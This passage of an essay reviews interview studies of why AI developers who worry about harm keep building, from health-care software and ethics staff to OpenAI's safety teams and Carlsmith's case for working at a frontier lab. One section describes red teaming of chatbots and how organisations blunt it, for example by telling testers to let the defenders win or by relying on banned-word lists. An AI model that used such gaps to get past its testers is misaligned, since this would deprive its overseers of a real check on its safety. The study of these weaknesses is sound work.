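Both lists have eight entries, but they only partly match. Both include appealing to benefits, comparing the software with something worse, and passing responsibility along. But none of the team's categories involves blaming or dehumanizing patients, the harshest items on Bandura's list. Nichol and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim Bandura's mechanism was at work in these developers, only that the remarks resemble those that researchers have recorded in other fields.

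Other interviewees accepted responsibility. One said developers would share the blame if the software wrongly flagged someone who then went through a gruelling treatment. Another had steered a separate modelling team away from predicting costs, which are easy to measure but can lead to irrelevant or harmful predictions. In a fuller analysis published in 2024, the researchers found that 70% of the 40 interviewees had said something that showed moral engagement. Most of those remarks showed only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer interviewees accepted responsibility, or discussed conflicts of interest or what they could do.

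The 2022 analysis found that almost no one made both engaged and disengaged remarks. If that still held for the 2024 count, the disengaged group contained about a dozen people at most, plus the few who made both kinds, and the account would describe a minority of these developers.

The groups also seem less distinct when one follows individual participants through the paper. Participant 26, who supplied the example of relying on regulation, also said they probably wouldn't be working at the company if they didn't think patients would benefit. They had noticed a possible harm, raised it with the company and received an answer, which is roughly what a responsible employee should do. Participant 20, who thought identity theft was worse than a leaked diagnosis, was also unhappy about misuse but resigned to it, because "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do".

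### Moral choices that look technical

Participant 24, from the same interviews, disagreed that developers have little say. This person described building software that decides insurance claims, and said a data scientist has "tremendous powers" because managers don't understand the settings.

Here is how a setting can be a moral choice (the numbers are invented). An insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not. A developer has to choose how suspicious the software should be:

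| Setting | Invalid claims denied | Valid claims denied | Share of denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Lenient | 50 | 9 | 85% |

Engineers call the share of denials that are correct *precision*, and the share of invalid claims caught (90% or 50% here) *recall*. Choosing the lenient setting means paying 40 more bad claims so that 51 more people get money they are owed. Whether that is worth it can't be calculated. Participant 24 would rather pay claims than deny them, and said they would tune the software that way. Another developer might choose the strict setting because it catches more invalid claims, without thinking of it as a decision about patients.

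Tricia Griffin found this view to be common. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* draws on 40 interviews that Griffin, then a doctoral researcher at Maastricht University, conducted with developers in several countries between February and October 2022. The developers had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons, but they often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making and very often thought of their choices as purely technical.

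Griffin's interviewees did show some concern about ethics, though. Only three of the 40 knew nothing of the ethical debates in their field, and ten could discuss them in some depth. Twenty-seven said that in the previous five years they had been unsure what the right thing to do was with a dataset or model. Griffin asked where they had gone, or would go, for help. Fifteen named trusted colleagues, 11 named managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although close to 100 exist for AI. Only one interviewee would have asked the people affected by the system.

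These answers don't fit well with the idea that developers push responsibility away. Someone who takes a dilemma to a colleague has accepted that it is partly theirs. One robotics researcher knew that the work might eventually put members of their own community out of a job, but hadn't sought help because the incentives rewarded the researcher's productivity. Four interviewees knew the right course but were unable to take it, and three of them left their team or company over it.

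Griffin agreed with interviewees not to discuss particular projects or employers. This protected them and may be why they spoke so freely, but it means nobody can check whether the interviewee who agonised over a dataset changed it.

### "Somebody else's job"

In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) of the University of Warwick asked 15 researchers directly about catastrophe, in interviews of 30 to 80 minutes. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams grouped the responses under four themes.

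They called the most striking theme the *engineering mindset*, an overriding interest in how things work and in building them. One senior AI researcher wished he never had to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Another cared little about applications and wanted to know what thinking is. These researchers treated an interest in governance as a taste that a scientist might not share, though they didn't claim that governing dangerous technology was unimportant. A computer scientist said that people building AGI know someone will have to create laws and institutions to control it, but think "it's somebody else's job".

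That phrase is the closest these studies come to stating the view, but it fits Bandura's theory poorly. Moral disengagement removes guilt that would otherwise arise, whereas the people Nathan and Hyams describe seem mostly to be absorbed in something else. Nathan and Hyams point out that scientists get quick feedback and a sense of progress from their work, and may find politics irrational and slow.

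Under *self-government*, interviewees described what happens when no one else takes responsibility. One said self-governance was the only kind of governance that seemed to be happening in AI. A biologist complained that his field didn't particularly want to govern itself but couldn't get anyone else to do it. He had helped set up a voluntary consortium of companies that make DNA to order, and the consortium covered around 80% of orders. In doing so, he had to argue against people who said a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. Their argument is the same as the one in the "off-label use" remark from the health-care interviews.

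Under the third theme, *pure incentives*, interviewees often explained behaviour by money and careers. In their account, technical work pays best, so the best problem-solvers do that instead of working on political problems, and some technical experts who try policy in Washington go back to research in California for the salary. Interviewees mostly approved of academic incentives and had mixed opinions of commercial ones. A senior academic who also had a role in a company developing AI hesitated when pressed on what might be done now to make the technology safer, then suggested regulating big tech.

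The *norms and persuasion* category covers moral reasons and changes of fashion. The biologist preferred to look for arrangements that suited everyone and said he wasn't trying to convince anybody, though he admitted that he must once have become convinced himself. Others thought the culture would change quickly after a prominent disaster. A few said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, kept people working on governance.

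Nathan and Hyams argue that early researchers have more influence than they think, citing David Collingridge's 1980 claim that by the time a technology has matured it may be too late to change it. The interviewees tended to ignore that influence in their own work while holding lively opinions about neighbouring fields. One researcher who knew the rules on DNA synthesis was amazed that protein designers had none. If this pattern is general, the people best able to steer a technology are the least interested in doing so.

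The sample makes it hard to tell how common this view is among developers. Interviewees often described colleagues as uninterested in governance and themselves as exceptions. Nathan and Hyams suggest two possible reasons. Scientists may care more than they admit to one another, and so seem more indifferent than they are. Or the people who agreed to an interview about catastrophic risk may really have been exceptions. Nathan and Hyams don't choose between these explanations. The journal received their paper in January 2021, so the interviews probably predate most of the public debate about AI and extinction.

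### Four excuses and their replies

*Excuses, excuses* (2025), by Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie, later examined whether developers' excuses are valid. It starts from the contradiction that developers are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents. The article draws on earlier studies of developers, 12 of them according to a Devdiscourse news summary, *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025). The summary lists four excuses and the authors' reply to each.

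The excuse of intention is that developers are responsible only for the uses they intended. The paper replies that someone who can foresee a misuse should at least design against it. This reply works well for a product with one purpose and an obvious abuse, such as a location tracker that a stalker could use. It is less convincing for a general language model, whose developers can foresee thousands of misuses and couldn't block them all without making the model useless. They would still have a duty to prevent some misuse, but the reply leaves open how much.

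Some developers plead ignorance, saying that nobody can predict how a system will be used. According to the authors, the people who select, organise and refine the data are best placed to anticipate this. That is probably true of some problems, such as a dataset that leaves out older patients. But even these people may foresee other problems poorly, and one of the health-care developers was most frightened by models that predict well for reasons nobody knows.

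The paper is more sympathetic to the excuse of compulsion, that the company told developers to do it. It accepts that the pressure is real but argues that developers still have discretion over parameters and thresholds. That discretion can be considerable. In the insurance example, Participant 24 could decide how many valid claims the software would deny, though perhaps not whether the insurer should use software to deny claims at all.

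The last excuse is that harms such as bias and lost jobs inevitably come with progress. The authors reply that if a harm is bound to come, there is more reason to prepare for it. This seems right, but people at frontier companies usually make a different claim, that the technology is coming no matter who builds it. Someone can believe that and still work hard to prevent harm.

The paper blames developers less than its title might suggest. It takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre three conditions for being a moral agent at work. People must see themselves as more than their role, have a community to which they can submit their choices for scrutiny, and work somewhere that lets them act. The paper concludes that developers meet the first condition but lack a strong community of this kind, and that their workplaces often make it hard to act. Devdiscourse reports that some developers,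 when asked to build something unethical, deliberately wrote bad code, which suggests they still felt responsible.

### Surprise and moral ambivalence

One remark in the health-care table doesn't fit easily under any of these headings. The developer who thought machine learning had so much to offer medicine had just said that it was amplifying harm to people of colour and other minorities. The team coded this as disengagement, but it could equally be *moral ambivalence*, which means believing both that one's work is good and that it may do serious harm. An ambivalent person is still aware of the harm and may have good arguments for both continuing and stopping.

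For *Bright and Dark Imagining*, a study in the *Academy of Management Journal*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 69 professionals who create AI to learn what people do with thoughts of both good and bad outcomes while they work. One of them, Ellen, found the possibilities of AI and other new technologies "intriguing and frightening at the same time", and added that there would always be bad actors who used things for purposes nobody had intended. She expressed ambivalence and, almost at once, offered the excuse that the harm was not intended.

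Hagtvedt and colleagues argue that people doing creative work normally judge an idea by whether it is new and useful, and look only a short way ahead. When something in the work surprises them, the surprise leads them to imagine the idea's future, including its effects on people who will have no part in developing it. The researchers chose the word *imagining* deliberately. A new idea has countless possible futures, and gathering information beforehand can't reveal which one will happen, so the creator has to construct a picture of them.

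This imagining can be bright or dark. In bright imagining, creators separate moral issues from the development of the idea. They work with relatively few constraints and rely on systematic safeguards to deal with anything harmful. In dark imagining, creators consider moral issues while developing the idea. They accept limits for moral reasons, and those limits push them towards different solutions.

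Suppose a team building software to classify facial expressions discovers that it can also detect signs of depression. (This example is not from the study.) One engineer, thinking of the benefits, imagines early diagnosis, sends the privacy question to the review board and works on accuracy. Another thinks of the harms and imagines an employer using the software to screen job applicants. She decides that the images must never leave the user's phone, which rules out the model she had planned, so she has to invent a smaller one.

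The bright engineer looks much like the people who said that regulation prevents harms. Whether she has evaded responsibility depends on the review board. She has divided the labour sensibly if the board is competent and can stop the product, but if it approves everything, nobody is dealing with the problem. The two ways of dealing with a moral issue that Hagtvedt and colleagues describe therefore don't separate good developers from bad ones.

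Their explanation also puts less weight on character. Earlier research on creativity and ethics mostly focused on which kinds of people behave badly, and later accounts of the scientists who developed nuclear technology blamed hubris or a fascination with the work. If surprises start the process, the same person might ignore consequences one month and think hard about them the next. This would fit the findings of Nichol and colleagues, who looked for personal or organisational characteristics associated with a greater appreciation of harms and found none. But *Bright and Dark Imagining* is an inductive study that draws its explanation from the interviews, so testing it would take a new group of developers, ideally observed while the surprises happen.

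### Excuse or accurate report?

Whether a remark is an excuse depends partly on whether it is true. "The clinician decides" is true where clinicians have the time and information to disagree with the software, and close to false where busy staff follow its scores by habit. Nichol and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration's rules cover only a relatively small subset of these predictive tools. A developer who counts on the agency to catch a dangerous model would therefore often be wrong, while one who relies on some other federal law, as Participant 26 did, may be right.

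The same goes for claims to have little power. An engineer several levels below the people who approve a launch is right to say the decision isn't hers. Accepting responsibility wouldn't give her more influence, as *ethics entrepreneurs*, employees who promote ethics work without the authority to require it, tend to discover. But lack of power can't be the whole explanation for the health-care group. Sixteen of the 40 were senior managers and another nine had some managerial duties. Nearly half worked in organisations of 50 people or fewer, where responsibility is spread among fewer people. The team doesn't report whether the disengaged remarks came mainly from the managers or from the 15 people without managerial duties. Knowing that would do much to settle how much of this is evasion.

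Calling a remark disengagement also presupposes that the speaker is doing something wrong. *A Cluster Analysis of the Acceptance of a Contact Tracing App*, a study of Italy's Covid app, treats people who decided against the app as disengaging from a moral obligation, and analyses their reasons with Bandura's list. Some of those people may have judged that the app wasn't worth the loss of privacy. Similarly, a developer who says that doctors' gut decisions are worse than an algorithm's may be making an excuse or may have read the evidence on doctors' decisions. Researchers can't tell which without taking a position on that evidence.

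An experiment could separate the explanations better than more interviews of the same kind. If developers distance themselves psychologically from harm, reducing that distance should change how they think, but if they merely lack power, it should make little difference to what they do. *Machine learning for precision medicine* reports a step toward such an experiment, in which developers worked on an imaginary health-care system while picturing themselves as one of the people it would affect. The exercise encouraged awareness of the consequences for others, but awareness may not change what developers do. Most of the engaged remarks in the health-care interviews already showed awareness, and few of those developers described doing anything to prevent the harm.

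### From hospital software to catastrophe

Most of the people in these studies weren't building general-purpose models. The health-care interviews took place before 2021, and Griffin finished hers the month before ChatGPT appeared. Only Nathan and Hyams set out to ask about catastrophe, and only seven or eight of their 15 interviewees worked on AI. Griffin is sceptical of the subject, and told Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* that "the fully sentient robot apocalypse is not nigh" and that technology executives have a financial incentive to talk about AGI as though it were close. It is reasonable to infer from these studies, though they don't directly show, that people who fear extinction assign responsibility in the same way as people who worry about biased hospital software.

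Some of the remarks carry over easily to catastrophic risk. "Not in my AI" becomes the claim that today's models are too weak to be dangerous, or that the danger lies in some other company's model. "The status quo is worse" becomes the hope that AI will cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. Remarks that depend on human oversight carry over badly. The health-care developers could point to a clinician who stood between the software and the patient. A developer who fears losing control of a system fears that nobody will be in that position, and "the machine doesn't make decisions" is not reassuring when a system acts on its own for hours.

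The scale of the harm also weakens the thought that one person's share of the responsibility is negligible. Suppose a developer's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to

$$10^{-9} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8$$

expected deaths, which is a great deal for one person to have caused, however many colleagues have done the same. But nobody can measure a contribution that small, or even be sure of its direction. A developer who believes that her work lowers the risk by one in a billion can do the same sum and conclude that she ought to stay.

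## The view that companies limit what worried staff can do

An engineer who accepts her share of the responsibility for harm may need a later launch date, money for a better dataset or a manager's agreement to drop a feature before she can act on it, and she controls none of these. One explanation of why worried people keep building is that many employees care about the harm, but the company's deadlines, targets and career structure determine whether their concerns lead to changes.

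On this view, a company could release a harmful product even if its staff were all conscientious and none were ignorant or self-deceiving, provided they could voice worries but not delay the release. To outsiders, it would look just like a company whose staff didn't care. The view also makes the testable prediction that whether a company acts on a concern depends more on what acting would cost it than on how strongly the employee feels.

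### Ethics staff and the launch date

Staff whose job is to raise concerns should be the best placed to get them acted on. Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed such staff, at companies with between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees. Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning and had no ethics role. The team included them to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

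Sociologists use the word *decoupling* for a gap between official policy and daily practice, and also for cases where people follow a policy without getting the intended results. For example, a head teacher might announce a new way of teaching and never find out whether the teachers use it, or the teachers might follow it faithfully while the pupils learn no more than before. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to the second problem, because it is hard to measure whether a product has become more ethical.

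Many of the ethics staff found product teams friendly, though some engineers became defensive or tried to hand the whole problem back. But the ethics staff lacked backing from senior managers. They often had no power to require a change, no budget for one, and no fixed point in a product's development at which anyone had to consult them. They therefore relied on persuasion, which is why Ali and colleagues call them ethics entrepreneurs. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who on a team had the most influence before presenting his results. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

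Launch schedules were the first obstacle for ethics staff. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers set release dates with investors in mind. Teams often came to the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious remedy, such as collecting new data, would delay the launch. Several interviewees described products for which the right solution was not to use AI at all, advice a team would probably not welcome so late.

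Metrics also limited what staff could do. Many technology companies steer by a "North Star" metric, a single number such as monthly users, and judge teams by their contribution to it. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that harm linked to the platform would cost the company more money than slowing the platform down. He never saw such proof while he was there, and without it the company carried on as before. Nobody had to prove that carrying on was harmless. When some ethics staff offered engineers tools that compared a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer.

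The third obstacle was constant reorganisation. James, for example, had three bosses during a three-month internship. Ethics entrepreneurs work through relationships, which they have to rebuild when they change teams, whereas engineers keep most of their skills.

When a company has no procedure that can stop a launch, individual employees have to try to stop it themselves. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at a previous company, left because he expected to find a problem just before a release and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds ran the greatest risk, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. People from these backgrounds were also often the most committed to the work. If they burn out or leave, the company loses its most persistent critics,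 even if nobody decided to silence them.

Some of what Ali and colleagues found fits the view less well. Siva, a director at a large company, said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias. The researchers present him as an example of missing support from above, but he saw no problem, so he isn't an example of a worried employee being held back. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is a very small sample, but the answers seem to show a lack of awareness more than limits imposed by the company.

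A few interviewees worked at companies that required an ethics assessment at the start of development and had a committee to review sensitive products. They mostly approved of these procedures. Comparing them with similar staff who had no such procedures comes close to testing the view that companies limit what worried staff can do, but the study didn't follow the products to see whether the compulsory reviews changed more of them.

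### What engineers objected to

Widder and colleagues asked a wider group of software engineers what had troubled them at work and what they had done about it. The average survey respondent had been writing code for 17 years. Of the 115 respondents, 17 described concerns about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Fewer mentioned the environment, lost jobs and inequality. None of the concerns the researchers list involves people losing control of an AI system.

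They also sorted the concerns by how much of the organisation's purpose each one called into question, which affected what happened next.

| What the concern challenged | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Possible errors in safety simulations of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding GPS coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client refused to discuss it, and a manager threatened to fire the engineer |
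| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain | No change to the code could have met the objection |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it pointless to object |

The same engineer raised the first two concerns. In the insurance case, the software used a property's location to decide whether it was eligible. Rounding the coordinates could move a house on the map, perhaps into a flood zone. He had lost belongings in a flood, and he suggested that the software return a third answer near a boundary, telling someone to check further. The client said she didn't care, and he eventually quit. In the crane case, recent accidents had made everyone anxious to get the simulations right, so his employer welcomed the warning. He presumably cared about both problems, but only the employer in the crane case stood to gain by listening. The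 view predicts these different responses, though the evidence is one man's account of two jobs.

Engineers who succeeded often gave reasons other than ethics. A machine learning researcher worried that facial identification, which picks a person out from many possible matches, would lead to surveillance. He moved the project to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by telling his managers that they lacked the staff for the harder task. Others resisted quietly, including one who only pretended to complete a task. Open confrontation sometimes worked too. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers reconsidered.

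Whether people felt able to act on their concerns depended a good deal on money. One interviewee could leave because he had inherited a life insurance payment. Another said that Indian engineers on American work visas have so little time to find a new job that they take whatever is available. After one person raised a concern, a director told them that their career in the aid sector was more or less over.

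A small model (not from the study) shows how such pressures can keep a worried person quiet. Let $V$ be how much an engineer wants to stop a harmful feature and $C$ how much she would mind being punished for objecting. If objecting stops the feature with probability $p$ and brings punishment with probability $q$, she should object when

$$pV > qC, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{V}{C} > \frac{q}{p}.$$

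Suppose an employee who objects to a feature alone has a 5% chance of stopping it and a 20% chance of being punished. She will speak up only if stopping the feature matters to her more than four times as much as avoiding the punishment. If ten colleagues object together, the chances might be 50% and 5%, and she will join them even if stopping the feature matters to her only a fifth as much as avoiding the punishment. So her silence in the first case is weak evidence of how worried she is. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees thought that managers take objections more seriously when they might lose a large group of employees. But only one interviewee brought up collective action through a union, and he had tried to organise one alone.

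### Which criticisms people feel able to make

Most disagreements at work never lead to threats or resignations. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examines smaller decisions about whether to speak up in meetings. It uses the term *license to critique* for people's sense that they are allowed to criticise a project.

Companies were reluctant to let the researchers watch real discussions, so the researchers recruited 16 people from existing groups and had each group play a card game for 90 minutes. Three groups worked at two companies, and the fourth was an activist collective. In each round, players drew a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, combined it with a user, such as a blind customer, or an event, and discussed what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately and asked how the game differed from talking about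 AI ethics at work.

Few of the company employees said anyone had forbidden criticism. One described large meetings where colleagues greeted a new technology with a stream of approving emojis, which made it hard to object. A woman who had heard that she was too negative at work had begun to voice disagreement only about the things she felt most strongly about.

The teams also shared an idea of what was "in scope". When someone at a large meeting brought up the climate impact of language models, colleagues answered that they had instructions to use the models. Engineers dismissed some possible harms as rare cases. One company's internal ethics forms covered matters such as whether a system used protected demographic information, but included little about the platform's effect on society. If a problem threatened a product's success, employees began to treat it as a product question instead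 of an ethical one. This is what one would expect if the view is right, and it also means that "ethics" became the name for problems the company could ignore without endangering a product.

What people were willing to say depended on who was listening. During the game, one employee was happy to discuss the monitoring software on company laptops, but she or he wouldn't have done so in front of managers. Another talked about privacy with her whole group but talked to only some of them about AI replacing workers. The one company team that played with its manager present reported no such difficulty. Its members had worked together on formal ethics reviews, so they may have been unusually comfortable with criticism.

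The activists held back as well. One would have liked to joke more but felt that such a critical group expected her to stay on topic. Another thought she might be uncomfortable raising concerns among AI developers because she knew less than they did. Groups without managers or launch dates evidently limit what their members say too, though activists don't risk their salaries by saying the wrong thing.

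### Red teams and the pressure to lose

Many companies pay people to criticise their systems, so a failure to hear criticism is probably not the only limit on worried staff. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before the public does, for example by trying to get a chatbot to produce dangerous instructions. A *blue team* defends the system and repairs the faults. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or something close to it. Five were university researchers, and most of the rest worked at or for technology companies. More than half had under a year's experience.

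In 11 of the interviews, people described red teaming that began only after the software was finished, and four described it happening just before release. Ren and colleagues identified three ways organisations then weakened the results.

*Resistance* is when the red team finds a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to make the change needed to fix it. One contractor's team was testing a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. The team also produced fake disaster reports, which the bosses at first liked enough to consider using for publicity. When the bosses understood what the attack showed about the system, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another red teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the blue team win, to save trouble later.

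*Inertia* means that testers find little because the way their organisation has set up the work discourages them from looking hard. Internal red teamers knew how their colleagues had trained a model, so they tended to attack where the defenders expected it. A manager told another tester to avoid any method already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it, although testing is supposed to check such assumptions.

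In *organisational mediocracy*, the company admits the harm and fixes just enough of it to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would aim to be the second worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. Some of the testing consisted of checking whether a system would repeat words from an official list of four or five thousand banned terms. Such testing will miss harmful advice that doesn't use any of those words.

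The red teams also had less standing than the people they were testing. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The banned-word lists are part of China's system of internet regulation, and most of these companies were building applications rather than the most capable models. The late testing is harder to attribute to local conditions, since Ali and colleagues' interviewees also complained of it. Not every company behaved this way. One team building a therapy system arranged for a counsellor to see test users who showed signs of distress, and considered this its duty.

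### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Some staff at frontier companies have the job of preventing a catastrophe, but none of the people in these studies did. The fullest public record of what happens to such staff comes from OpenAI.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote on social media that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received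 the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams.

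A month earlier, on 25 September, Altman had named Joshua Achiam to lead a new Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation". Panda described the team as responsible for keeping the company's models safe and aligned with human values. Platformer described its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone, which sounds more like explaining the company's aims than testing its models. How much safety work the company lost depends on which description is more accurate. Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic,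 an OpenAI competitor.

The latest episode, over OpenAI's safety staff, is still in dispute. On 11 July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report. OpenAI then denied it and said that the team remained, as an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted.

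The pattern in these events doesn't by itself show that OpenAI treated its safety teams worse than its other teams. Ali and colleagues found that technology companies reorganise constantly, so a safety team might not last long even at a company whose managers valued it. Superalignment existed for about ten months and Mission Alignment for about 16, but OpenAI hasn't published how long its product and research teams usually last. Leike's complaint is better evidence than the reorganisations because he described what happened while his team still existed.

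### What Hao's interviews add

Journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) covers much of the same period from inside. She interviewed about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives, about eight times as many frontier company staff as Field and colleagues reached.

Hao describes a company divided between Boomers, who wanted to develop and release AI quickly, and Doomers, who thought it might destroy humanity. Both expected AGI, and in her telling both concluded that people like themselves should control its development. Worried staff and the company were therefore not entirely separate sides, because some of the worried staff had helped to build the company and had wanted it to be at the front. Hao also reports that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT in 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic, a rival founded by former colleagues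 who worried about safety, was working on a chatbot. This competition had a similar effect to the investor expectations that Ali and colleagues' interviewees blamed for their deadlines.

The book is journalism, many of its sources are anonymous, and OpenAI declined to cooperate, so readers can't tell how many of the 90 would agree with a given passage. But it does report what people said in particular meetings, which the academic studies mostly leave out to protect their interviewees.

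### How much of the gap the company explains

The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had to ask product managers for the money to relabel a dataset, while Superalignment, a catastrophic-risk team, had a co-founder in charge and a public promise of a fifth of the company's computing power. But if Leike's account is right, even Superalignment had trouble getting what it needed, so studies of ethics staff may understate the problem at frontier companies. The reason may also differ, because a fairness review mainly takes time, whereas safety research on large models uses the same scarce computers as the next product.

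Widder and colleagues' distinction between concerns about a bug and concerns about a whole business probably applies to frontier AI companies better than the details of their cases do. A company can give a safety researcher another week of testing without changing its plans. A researcher who thinks nobody should be building such systems at all is closer to the engineer at the payday lender, who could hardly ask the founders to close down. If so, frontier companies could be quite responsive to limited worries but unable to respond to the largest one, and it would be misleading to ask simply whether a company "listens" to its safety staff.

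People who leave have an outsized influence on what the public knows. At a hypothetical company, staff might raise 100 concerns, the company might deal with 70 of them, and ten of the 30 people it disappoints might resign and talk to reporters. The reporters would hear only about failures, although the company acted on most of the concerns. A resignation with a public warning, such as one from Anthropic in 2026, gets far more attention than a meeting in which someone agrees to postpone a launch.

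There are biases in the other direction too. *Vox* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and promised to change the terms. Some people who left before then may have kept many criticisms to themselves. Nobody knows whether there are more unreported complaints than unreported successes.

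Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work. After Superalignment closed, OpenAI's researchers kept publishing on alignment, including a method announced in December 2024 for training models to reason about safety rules before answering. A dissolved team's members may even have more influence if they join the groups that build the models, as the company's explanations imply. A team can also keep its name but lose its budget or its access to the people who decide on launches. This makes the dispute over the Preparedness team hard to judge from outside. It would help to know how many people do the testing, how much computing power they have, and how often their findings have delayed a release.

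The view works best for staff who objected and can describe what happened next, and less well for those who never objected. In the game study, one employee thought ethics was a matter for a specialist committee, and Siva saw nothing to object to. Removing the obstacles might not change what such people do. Even when an employer does remove one, the effect may be modest. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents worked at a company that let anyone refuse to work on military software. This protects the person who refuses, but someone else can still build the software.

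Several people in that study found this out when they left. A contractor turned down work he thought unethical, and the client hired someone else. He later felt he would have been "in a better position ethically" if he had taken the contract and done the job badly.

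## The view that working inside a frontier company is the responsible choice

Many people at frontier companies take the job because they think that is better than leaving it to someone else, a conclusion the contractor reached in hindsight. They expect somebody to build extremely capable AI whether or not they take part, and they would rather the builders were people who fear it. Unlike the contractor, they mean to do the work well. If they are right, worry is one of their reasons for building AI, and ignorance, excuses or pressure from managers aren't needed to explain why worried people build it.

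The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full statement of this view in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include AI safety, to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that Anthropic might be the company responsible. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. The only acceptable reason he sees for trying is that someone else may build it otherwise.

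### The argument in six premises

People who share Carlsmith's conclusion don't all give the same reasons. Put together from his essay and from forum debates about taking such jobs, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will develop superintelligence whether or not this company does.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the developers are and how well they understand what they are building.
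3. Some of the work that would reduce the danger needs the newest models, which only the companies have.
4. Careful employees can change what their company does, and can warn outsiders about what they see.
5. The good a careful employee does in these ways outweighs the harm of helping the company.
6. The same person couldn't do more good somewhere else.

So a careful person who fears AI should work at a frontier company.

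Premise 5 is about the employee's own work. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says his decision doesn't depend on this. He writes that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm, though a particular job can still have the opposite effect.

Outsiders could check the claim in premise 3 that safety research needs the newest models by listing the main safety findings of the past few years and counting how many required a model that nobody outside the company could use. Access may not be enough, though. Carlsmith can help write Claude's instructions only at Anthropic, but he concedes that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions. Better instructions wouldn't help much with those systems.

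Premise 4, on influence and warnings, can also be checked. A company could publish how often worried employees delayed or changed a launch. What happened to OpenAI's safety teams is some evidence against the premise, but it comes from only one company.

Premise 1 is a forecast about particular companies and governments, so part of it can be tested by asking what they would do and watching how they respond when a rival slows down. Premise 2 is harder to test because nobody has built superintelligence, so there are no careful and careless cases to compare. The last two premises compare the actual world with one in which the person stayed away. Carlsmith makes this comparison for the whole company by imagining today's industry without Anthropic, and he feels worse about that world. But he adds that one has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

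### What Jasmine Sun heard

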